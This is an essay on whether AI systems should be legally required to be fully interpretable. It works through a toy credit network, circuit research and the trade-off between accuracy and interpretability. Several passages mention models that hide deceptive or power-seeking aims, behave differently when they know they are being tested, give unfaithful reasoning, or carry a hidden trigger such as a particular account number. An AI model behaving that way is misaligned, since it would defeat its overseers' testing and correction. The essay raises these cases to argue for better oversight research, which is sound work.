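# Should AI systems be required to be fully interpretable? The case against demanding complete explanations of model behaviour

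## What a demand for full interpretability asks for

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Most AI systems that attract public attention are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers set by an automatic training process rather than from instructions somebody wrote. Their engineers can often show that a network works well but can rarely say why it gave one answer and not another. Some people therefore want governments to bar AI systems from important uses, such as deciding on loans or running commands on a company's computers, unless humans can fully explain what the systems do.

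A model, meaning a trained program, is fully interpretable in the strict sense if humans can explain correctly and completely how it produces all its behaviour. A partial explanation is a true account of some part or aspect of a model's behaviour, given for a stated purpose. The dispute is over whether people need full interpretability to oversee an AI system, meaning to check, correct or stop it, or whether partial explanations are enough.

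### Why a trained network is opaque to its makers

Anyone who has a neural network's file can see everything in the network. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out, this includes the simulated neurons, the connections between them and which neurons activate when the AI answers a question. An invented example small enough to work by hand shows why someone can see all of this and still not understand it.

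Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, existing debt and missed payments, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has two units between the inputs and the score. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the results. It passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative, and this number is its activation. A single unit is simple. Jessica (2021), in *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes it as "a linear regression wrapped in a non-linear activation function". The score is a weighted sum of the two activations, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.3.

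| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Unit B | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −1.5 |

For an applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.5 and missed payments 0.4, unit A comes to 0.72 − 0.35 + 0.16 = 0.53, and unit B to −0.30 + 0.45 + 0.44 = 0.59. The score is 2.0 × 0.53 − 1.5 × 0.59 = 0.175, so the lender refuses. Every number is visible, but nobody chose the weights; training adjusted them until the scores fitted past repayment records. Unit A is hard to interpret. It rises with income and falls with debt, as a measure of wealth would, but it also rises with missed payments.

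A patient reader can still multiply everything out. For this applicant, missed payments lower the score. For a richer applicant, with income 0.9, debt 0.2 and missed payments 0.1, Unit B's total is negative, so the unit adds nothing to the score. Increasing this applicant's missed payments from 0.1 to 0.2 then raises the score from 1.96 to 2.04. A loan officer who concluded from the first applicant that missed payments always lower the score would be wrong.

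A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. A language model, with its billions of weights, is a black box, unlike the toy network, which a person can work through with a pencil in half an hour. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, whereas language models are, in a remark Amodei borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah, grown more than they are built. Anthropic's researchers found that most single neurons in a language model respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, much as unit A does, because mixing lets a network express more concepts than it has neurons.

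Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and activations. Researchers in this field have identified circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that each carry out one identifiable task. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Dallas triggers activity representing Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

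### Four demands that go by one name

A rule that calls for "explainable" or "transparent" AI can mean at least four things, and a company can satisfy one while failing the others.

The mildest demand is disclosure of the code and weights. The table above fully discloses the toy network. Disclosure lets outside experts run their own tests, which is useful, but a regulator who receives several billion numbers knows no more than the company that sent them about why the model behaves as it does.

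A refused applicant instead wants an explanation of one decision. One kind is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. In the example, income adds 1.89 to the score, debt subtracts 1.375 and missed payments subtract 0.34, which leaves 0.175. Another kind is a counterfactual explanation, a description of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Here, the lender would have approved the application if missed payments had been 0.25 instead of 0.4. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) argues that AI systems are not indecipherable by the notions of explanation that courts and statutes use, and that people can sometimes rightly demand explanations from them.

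The toy attribution is exact because the arithmetic is short. A black-box model can't be read directly, so someone has to apply a separate method to produce an after-the-fact, or "post-hoc", explanation. It is then an open question how faithful the explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what caused the output. "Missed payments lowered your score" is faithful for the poorer applicant and false for the richer one, though both might find it equally convincing.

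Explaining the whole model is a far larger demand, because the account has to cover every input, including those that nobody has tried. This is full interpretability. The toy network meets it. Write *i*, *d* and *m* for income, debt and missed payments, and three formulas cover every possible applicant:

- when both units are active, the score is 3.15*i* − 2.75*d* − 0.85*m*;
- when only unit A is active, it is 2.4*i* − 1.4*d* + 0.8*m*;
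- when only unit B is active, it is 0.75*i* − 1.35*d* − 1.65*m*.

For larger models, however, *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) offers a proof that no rule can require explanations to be both arbitrarily simple and arbitrarily accurate. The demand is heavier still when the explanation must come before the system is used. Experts can often explain an event after it has happened, according to *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021), but a law that makes an explanation a condition of use will in many cases amount to a ban.

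Finally, a rule can require companies to use only models that people can read. A model is interpretable by design if its form, such as a short rule list, makes a separate explanation unnecessary. The lender could replace its network with a printed table of points. However, Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common assumption that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable while deep neural networks are not. A person can't hold a weighted sum over several thousand inputs in mind, so a rule that lists approved types of model may allow many models that nobody can follow.

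### The case against, as Hinton put it

In a December 2018 interview with Wired, Geoffrey Hinton, who was then at Google and whose research did much to make neural networks work, said it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted that companies explain how their AI systems work. He gave three reasons. First, no simple rule lies behind a recognition decision. If there were an easy rule for telling whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have written it down long ago. Second, people can't explain most of what they do either, and make up a story when pressed. Third, regulators would do better to judge systems by how they perform, running experiments to see whether a system is biased or whether it kills fewer people than a human driver would.

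The argument about rules is sound for the cases Hinton had in mind, but it does not apply to every model. A credit applicant, unlike a photograph, is described by a few meaningful numbers, and the three formulas show that a compact and complete account of a scoring model can exist. Jessica's post quotes her co-blogger Keith's reply to the comparison with people, which Hinton also made in another talk from 2018, about how nobody can say how they recognise a handwritten 2. Keith answers that a prediction model is an abstraction, and that people can understand an abstraction even when they cannot understand the reality behind it. That is a good answer for a points table but a weaker one for a network that nobody designed in detail, and Keith himself concedes that abstractions can become too complex to follow.

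*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) reports that few researchers support regulating AI systems by their performance, though it accepts that there is a reasonable analogy with the law, which punishes people for their acts and not for their thoughts.

Peter Norvig, then Google's head of research, raised similar doubts before Hinton, in a speech in Sydney on 22 June 2017. Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) placed his doubts within a wider argument among leading researchers. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports his example of an applicant who is refused a loan and told they have too little collateral. The applicant cannot tell from this explanation whether the real reason was their skin colour, but someone who looks at all the lender's decisions together can detect the bias. Norvig still thought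 explanations were good to have, but argued that they needed an outside check.

David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further in a Wired op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018). According to Quartz's summary of the longer version, machine learning is useful because it can work with more variables than people can, so simplifying a model until people can follow it removes the reason for using it. He wanted the public to decide what a system should optimise, such as whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety, and to leave its internal workings alone.

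Hinton, Norvig and Weinberger were all thinking mainly of systems with one narrow job, where it is fairly clear what good performance means. The case for requiring full interpretability is stronger for AI systems that do open-ended work, because their performance is harder to measure.

### The case for looking inside

Amodei's 2025 essay gives four reasons why opacity is dangerous or harmful. The first is that training could produce a model with hidden aims, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power, though nobody intended it. Testing from outside is a poor way to find out, because the model may deceive its testers; he compares it to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Opacity also leaves the size of this danger unsettled. Nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, so neither those who believe in the danger nor those who dismiss it have evidence that would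 change their minds.

He next considers misuse. Companies try to stop their models from helping people make biological or cyber weapons, but people can trick a model in a great many ways, and at present researchers can only discover these tricks by stumbling on them. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model holds, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically. Opacity also prevents these models from being used at all where the law requires an explanation, as in his example of mortgage assessment. Lastly, models predict DNA and protein data well, but often in ways that teach biologists nothing, and interpretability could help biologists understand what lies behind the predictions. He writes of the most powerful future systems that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

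Amodei has kept to this line in 2026. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), sets out the dangers of AI systems more capable than any human expert. Its central passage on interpretability, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that seeing how a model works allows people, in principle, to deduce what it might do in a situation they cannot test. That is the best reply to Hinton in this literature, because performance tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to stage. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed how well developers can look inside a model as one of the factors that determine whether they lose control of it.

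Yet Amodei does not ask for full interpretability. His goal in 2025 was something like a medical scan, with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems. Such a scan would give a partial explanation for a specific purpose. He thought it made no sense at that stage to compel companies to perform one, since it was unclear what a law should require, and he preferred to make them disclose their safety practices. Someone who wants the stricter rule can still build on his reasons, because any partial explanation leaves some of the model unexplained, and that part could contain a hidden aim. This argument deserves a proper answer for models that could do great harm.

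### Two cases, and the decisions to take

Whether the strict demand is sensible depends heavily on the system. A lender's scoring model, for example, takes a few inputs from an application and returns a score, and it does this thousands of times. Repayment records later show how good the scores were, each refused applicant has a fair claim to a reason, and interpretable alternatives exist.

The other case is a frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time, working as a software agent. A company gives it a task in ordinary words, such as repairing a fault in a payment system, and it reads files, runs commands and changes code with little supervision. Nobody has a readable list of rules that could do this work. The agent does produce two kinds of text that look like explanations, but either may be unfaithful. One is its written reasoning (also called chain of thought), the text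 it produces while working towards an answer. The other is an introspective report, a person's or a model's own statement of why it did something, such as the agent's reply when an engineer asks why it deleted a file. Tests have a weakness too, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness).

For either system, a rule-maker has to settle the following questions in order, because the answer to one can change the later ones or make them unnecessary.

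1. Decide whether anyone can produce a complete explanation of the model. If nobody can, a rule that demands one is a ban and should be debated as a ban.
2. Estimate what the demand would cost in accuracy and capability, including the cost of replacing the model with a readable one.
3. Compare the demand with what the law and employers ask of people who do the same job.
4. Name who needs an explanation and what they will do with it, then choose the kind that serves them.
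5. Say how somebody will check that the explanation is true of the model.
6. Find out whether people who receive the explanation actually catch more errors.
7. Decide what other evidence of safety counts, and how much of it can stand in for explanation.
8. Write the requirement so that a company can tell whether it has complied and an inspector can tell whether it has not.

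## Whether a complete explanation of a large model can be had

Three formulas completely explain the toy credit network, which has eight weights. A frontier language model may have a trillion, and a rule-maker who wants an equally complete explanation of it needs to know whether anyone could write one. One argument, based on size alone, is that no explanation a person could grasp would ever be complete, however good the tools became. Researchers' attempts to explain real networks, large and small, also provide evidence.

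### The argument from size

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers have conflicting aims, because they want a description of a huge model to be both highly detailed and short enough for a person to work with. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could distil the model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, the model itself could probably be made far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.

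An explanation that correctly predicted everything a language model does would itself be a working language model, because anyone who followed it, by hand or by machine, would get the same outputs. This would be true even if the explanation were only a paragraph long.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. English text of that size, at six bytes per word including the space, would contain about 333 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 2,500 years to finish it. Nobody would read weights as prose, and much of the file may be redundant, but an explanation a thousand times shorter would still take two and a half years of reading day and night.

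A short explanation of a large model has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the rare cases. They think much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these situations are often the dangerous ones. An inspector could easily miss such a gap. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagines destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-4, and suggests that the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. An inspector who judged an explanation by its average score could therefore approve one that omitted nearly all of the model.

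A complete explanation might also be less useful than it sounds. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there. For example, a chess program's source code completely explains every move, yet its programmer has to run the program to find out what it will play.

### Looking up a part without holding the whole

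The argument from size rules out an explanation that is both complete and short, but not a long one that people can search as they would an encyclopedia, without reading all of it.

If the lender's network had 100 units instead of two, with the same three inputs, it would have 400 weights. Each unit has a boundary between the applicants for whom it is active and those for whom it is inactive. Together, the 100 boundaries can divide applicants into as many as 9,902 groups, each with its own formula. A complete list of formulas could run to nearly 30,000 numbers, more than 70 times as many as the network contains. Nobody could keep that list in mind, but a clerk with a search tool could find the formula for a given applicant and say exactly how much another missed payment would count against them. For explaining single decisions, this is as good as the three formulas were for the smaller network.

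People may also need to train and study a large model before they can find a short explanation of it, which weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's inference that such an explanation would make the model unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. If so, the length of an explanation depends on what the network has learned, not on how many weights it used to learn it. But a language model has learned a great deal, so its explanation would still be long.

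It is less clear whether looking things up would work for a language model. Leo Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the search for complete understanding. One commenter on the post thinks that even being able to answer any specific question about a model, given plenty of time, is unattainable if the answers have to be certain. To be sure of one answer, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which means dealing with all the detail the question was supposed to avoid.

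The lender doesn't have this problem because each formula is exact for its group and the other 9,901 don't affect it. In a language model, the parts interfere with one another. Some compensate when researchers disable a nearby part, a behaviour called self-repair, and others lower the probability of the answer that the rest of the model makes more likely. An engineer investigating why the agent deleted a file might correctly explain the parts that handle file commands and still be unable to rule out a cause elsewhere in the model.

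Other AI systems could do much of the work of interpreting a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the usual procedure. Software first splits the model's activity into features, patterns that each ideally stand for one concept. A language model then reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model uses the description to predict how strongly new passages will activate the feature, and a close match counts as confirmation of the description. This lets a few people analyse a model with billions of weights.

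The same survey warns that the model writing the descriptions can repeat one systematic error in all of them, and that people may find it hard to inspect the finished analysis. Among other safeguards, Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of perhaps 5%. For a million features, that is 50,000 descriptions. At ten minutes each, the review would take one person about five working years, which a large company could afford. A rule that humans must be able to explain the system should state whether checking a sample of machine-written explanations is enough, because under a strict reading it is not.

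### What researchers have traced in large models

The most detailed early attempt to explain a large model is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). The team, at Google DeepMind, studied one narrow skill in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. To answer a multiple-choice question, Chinchilla has to identify the right answer and produce the matching letter, A, B, C or D. The researchers studied only how it picks the letter and left aside how it identifies the answer.

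Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers contains 64 attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another, and one block of ordinary neurons, making 5,200 components in total. The researchers measured how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter and found that 45 of them, under 1%, supplied 80% of the positive effect. They then ran the model on one question while inserting the activity of those 45 components from another question. The model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question, so the components did cause the choice.

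Explaining what the components respond to proved harder. The team hypothesised that the most important heads track "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by altering the questions. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory line made no significant difference. When they replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, their simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the usual measure of prediction error. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla itself did badly on that version. The researchers described the heads' behaviour in a few lines of code, but cautioned that the names in it were correct only to a first approximation. They could not say how the heads would treat a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

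Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as a failure, writing that it took months of intensive work and that the identified components did worse when the task format changed "just slightly". This is a little harsh, since the components did no worse under the slightest changes, but the main point holds. Lieberum and colleagues themselves call the work very labour-intensive and their account partial. The account covers the last steps of one skill, on six subjects that the model was good at.

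Anthropic's researchers published a faster method, attribution graphs, in March 2025. They build a stand-in for the model out of more readable parts, run it on a single prompt, and draw a diagram of which parts influenced which in producing the answer. The Dallas, Texas and Austin example came from this work. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also said that the cases they published were successes, and that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and an agent repairing a payment system may go through many thousands of words in one job. Barez and colleagues add that fine-grained analysis of the largest models takes a lot of computation and is sometimes intractable.

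These results do not support Hendrycks and Hiscott's harsher verdict that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical gains, including better language model designs that came from discovering one type of circuit. None of these gains required a complete explanation of a model, so partial explanations can evidently be useful.

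### One small network, three explanations

If a complete explanation is possible for any network, it should be possible for a small one that does a task mathematicians fully understand. Three teams in turn studied such a network, which has one hidden layer. It receives two ways of reordering five objects and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so there are 14,400 input pairs, and a computer can check every answer in about two seconds.

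*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gave the first account. Each reordering can be represented as a grid of numbers, called a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one reordering after the other. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and reads off the answer. Two patterns predicted by this theory accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the components that were essential under the theory destroyed performance, while removing the rest did no harm and often helped. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits that networks learn on this task.

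Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). Apart from a simple special case, they found no sign that it multiplied matrices. Instead, its neurons sorted the reorderings into families called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place. A neuron reacts when a given object is certainly not in a given place, and 25 such facts, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify the answer. Most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well, and Stander and colleagues could not reproduce the rest.

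They also tested their account by interfering with the network. If the account was right, reversing the sign of the signals from one input would ruin the calculation, but reversing the signals from both would make no difference. As predicted, accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. Stander and colleagues, too, wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the network, but they warned that even in so simple a setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

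The warning applied to their own account. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had no precise picture of how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the multiplication step. The coset account fit many different sets of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' own account combines the two. In it, the neurons are built from small sets of vectors, which can be pictured as arrows, and every reordering only shuffles the arrows within a set.

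Wu and colleagues also set a harder test. If people really understand a network, they reasoned, they should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without trying every input. They wrote a program that works as follows:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
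3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get all of these right.

Wu and colleagues ran the program on 100 trained networks whose true accuracy was nearly perfect. Using the coset account, the program could not guarantee any level of accuracy above zero for any of them. Using the new account, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The guarantee was still zero for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these did not work as the new account described. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. They concede that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, since the program's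 estimate may have been too low. They also repeated the coset team's interference tests on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results still supported that account, even though the same tests had persuaded careful researchers that it was right.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) returned to the same task in November, nearly four years after the first "complete" account of a network small enough to fit on any laptop. It uses only the multiplication table and the way reorderings act on the inputs to compute, before training starts, where training will lead. An inspector should expect that a company claiming to have fully explained its model believes the claim but is mistaken.

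Other small networks have been just as hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and similar numbers), trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a network as fully understood only if the explanation shows why the network is as accurate as it is, and rests on no more unexplained coincidences than training itself introduced. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into one with 432 and failed. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, but most of the other 11 had too many connections to untangle.

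ARC's results also bear on the argument from size. Understanding the 32-parameter network allowed ARC's researchers to build a better one by hand, raising accuracy from 98.5% to 99.99%. This fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's suggestion that anyone who fully understood a model could improve on it. For the harder task, the readable version that ARC built was more accurate than the trained network, at 99% against 95.3%, but it was also larger, with 22 hidden neurons instead of 16.

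ARC suspects that researchers have neglected such networks partly because of confusion about what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also calls for the field to examine its concepts and assumptions. A statute that requires "full explanation" without defining it would leave inspectors and courts to decide what the term means, when specialists have not agreed on an answer.

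### The case for aiming at complete understanding anyway

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, knows this record and still thinks complete understanding is the right goal. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a patchy and sometimes misleading picture. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two theories predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model might be hiding its aims. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working on future models.

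His programme measures explanations against tests that get stricter over time. To test a description of a feature, researchers replace the feature's real activity with the activity the description predicts and see whether the model performs as well as before. To test a proposed circuit, they check whether it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain. On the strictest tests that Gao and others can devise, every existing method scores "precisely zero", so researchers use looser tests for now and tighten them as methods improve.

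Gao points to progress since 2022, when the best account of one simple language skill in a small model involved more than two dozen attention heads and left out the ordinary neurons. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, though only in models trained from the start to be readable. He hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers would learn how to tackle GPT-2. He concedes that complete understanding "might not even be possible".

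The strongest reason for wanting a complete explanation is still that a partial one might miss a hidden aim. Investigators could explain 99% of the payment-system agent's workings and overlook a mechanism that does nothing until the agent sees a particular account number. Only a complete explanation can rule out such a mechanism. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding. Barez and colleagues accept much of the argument. Of the six research approaches they compare, they judge the ambitious one the most suitable when the main goal is to guarantee that a model won't behave harmfully in the long run, and the hardest for a deceptive model to defeat. They also rate it poor at scaling to large models.

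The argument is sound and is a good reason to fund the research, but it shows only what a guarantee would require, not that anyone can provide one. A legislature can forbid the use of a model nobody fully understands, but doing so won't produce that understanding.

Some guarantees also need much less than full interpretability. If the lender records income, debt and missed payments in steps of 0.01, there are just over a million possible applicants. A computer can score them all and check that none gets an unlawful result, without any explanation of the model. Wu and colleagues' program shows a second method, in which a good explanation of the main mechanism guarantees one property of the whole network. Neither method is available for a frontier agent today, because it has too many possible inputs to test and nobody has an explanation good enough to replace testing them.

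### The first decision, for the lender and for the agent

Whether a lender can fully explain its model depends on the model's form. A lender can give a complete account of a points table or a small network with few inputs, even if the account runs to thousands of formulas and people consult it by computer. ARC notes that the number of such formulas grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a lender that uses a deep network should expect to be unable to comply with a demand for full interpretability. A rule-maker can reasonably make that demand of lenders if the readable models are good enough for the job.

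As of late 2026, a complete explanation of the agent is not possible. Barez and colleagues find that the results of ambitious interpretability still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and that it is unclear whether they will carry over to frontier models. For now, a law that required a complete explanation would ban every frontier language model from the uses the law covered. Someone who is worried enough about hidden aims may want such a ban.

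The answer may change, particularly if AI systems take over more of the analysis, so a ban of this kind should specify what evidence would reopen the question. ARC's researchers suggest a sensible early sign. They write that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

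## What the demand costs in accuracy and capability

A company required to make its AI fully interpretable can either explain its existing model or replace it with one that is interpretable by design. Nobody can completely explain a large neural network, so meeting the requirement usually means replacing the model. The resulting losses include the extra mistakes the interpretable model makes, the extra money and time needed to build and run it, and any jobs it cannot do. For tables of data, such as loan applications, researchers have repeatedly found these losses to be small. For language models they are very large, and nobody can currently build, at any price, a fully interpretable model that could do the work of a language-model agent.

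### The formal argument and Rudin's reply

Take all the models anyone could build for a task, and call a model's error the share of future cases it gets wrong. The readable models are a subset of all the models, so:

lowest error among readable models ≥ lowest error among all models

The best fully interpretable model can't perform better than the best model overall, because it is chosen from a subset of all models. This doesn't tell us how large the difference is, and it may be zero.

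The inequality also concerns the best models that could exist, but a lender gets whichever model its training process selects based on a limited number of past loans. A wider choice of models is more likely to include a very good one, but it also makes training more likely to select a bad one that happens to fit those loan records.

Suppose the lender sorts applicants into ten bands for each of income, debt and missed payments, which makes 1,000 groups, and has three past loans in each group. Only missed payments affect repayment. In the lower five bands for missed payments, 80% of applicants repay, and in the upper five, 20% do. A one-line rule that approves the lower bands is wrong 20% of the time, and no model can do better. A more flexible model looks up each applicant's group and follows the majority of its three past loans. In 10.4% of groups, that majority is misleading by chance and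 the model is wrong 80% of the time, which raises its overall error to about 26%. With thirty loans in each group, the lookup model would almost never misjudge a group, and its error would also fall to about 20%. If repayment depended on an intricate combination of income and debt, the lookup model would be more accurate than the one-line rule.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that for most tasks, many different models are almost equally accurate. If this collection, called the Rashomon set, is large, it probably includes at least one model simple enough to read. Rudin also thinks analysts can improve a readable model step by step, by studying its mistakes and adding better inputs. She suspects that many of the "hidden patterns"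 people credit black boxes with finding are accidents of the training data.

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply that Rudin has not shown that these sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. They add that a decision tree becomes unreadable if it grows without limit. Even if a good readable model exists, it may be hard to find. Finding the best decision tree is an NP-hard problem, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

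Crook and colleagues' most persuasive evidence is historical. For decades, researchers tried to recognise images and process language using features designed by hand. The results were poor, even though almost everyone can see and talk. Networks that learned their own features did far better. Crook and colleagues conclude that some domains contain patterns too complex for simple models to learn. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often avoid fitting noise in the data, even when they have more parameters than training examples. A lender therefore can't count on the smaller class of models to perform better, as it did in the example above.

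Crook and colleagues propose adding development time to the comparison. More time can yield a model that is both more accurate and easier to explain, but in any fixed amount of time a developer may still have to choose between the two. They ask for equal time for both approaches, so if one team gets six months to refine a readable model, another should get six months to work out how the black box behaves.

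Rudin's argument is therefore a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will find one. For any particular task, they can find out by building both kinds of model and testing them on the same cases.

### What researchers have found on tables of data

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, a neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, reached 0.77.

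The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because a readable rule-based model trained on the same kind of records had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A system that acted on the pattern would have sent asthmatics home without that treatment. The neural network had probably learned it too, and nobody could tell how many similar patterns it contained.

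Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using records of 14,199 patients. Their readable model adds up one curve for each input and a few charts for pairs of inputs, all of which a doctor can inspect. It scored 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The readable model also contained the asthma pattern and rated patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain as safer, but doctors could see these curves and correct them.

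The study is a strong argument for readable models because it shows that the usual test of accuracy can mislead. Researchers normally test a model on records held back from training. Here those records came from the same hospitals as the training data, so a model that treated asthma as protective against death from pneumonia scored better than one that did not. Correcting the curve would have saved lives but lowered the measured accuracy. An inspector who asked about asthma could have found the fault in a black box by changing that one input and watching the predicted risk, but a readable model also reveals faults that nobody thought to ask about.

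The toy credit network has a fault of this kind, because it raises a richer applicant's score for missing more payments. This may be because the lender's staff used to chase wealthy late payers harder than others. A credit officer who read the formula would at least ask why missed payments raised the score.

COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is the other standard example. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program that finds the best short list of rules for a set of records. On data from Broward County, Florida, one of its lists predicted a new arrest within two years for:

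- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicted no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, with both right about two-thirds of the time. This is good evidence that the courts gained no accuracy by using a score they could not read. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, since COMPAS was unreadable mainly because its owner kept it secret.

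In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on home-equity loans and challenged researchers to explain black-box models trained on it. Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Rudin, entered an interpretable model instead. Their model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), groups the inputs into a few meaningful subscores and combines those into a risk estimate. They reported that it was as accurate as neural networks trained on the same data.

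*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models that predict by adding up curves with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tables of data. After 68,500 training runs, it concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. But *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) described a large neural network, trained on millions of artificial tables, that nobody can read and that beat earlier methods by a wide margin on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. Requiring a readable scoring model may therefore sacrifice more accuracy than older comparisons suggest, and a regulator should ask for a current comparison.

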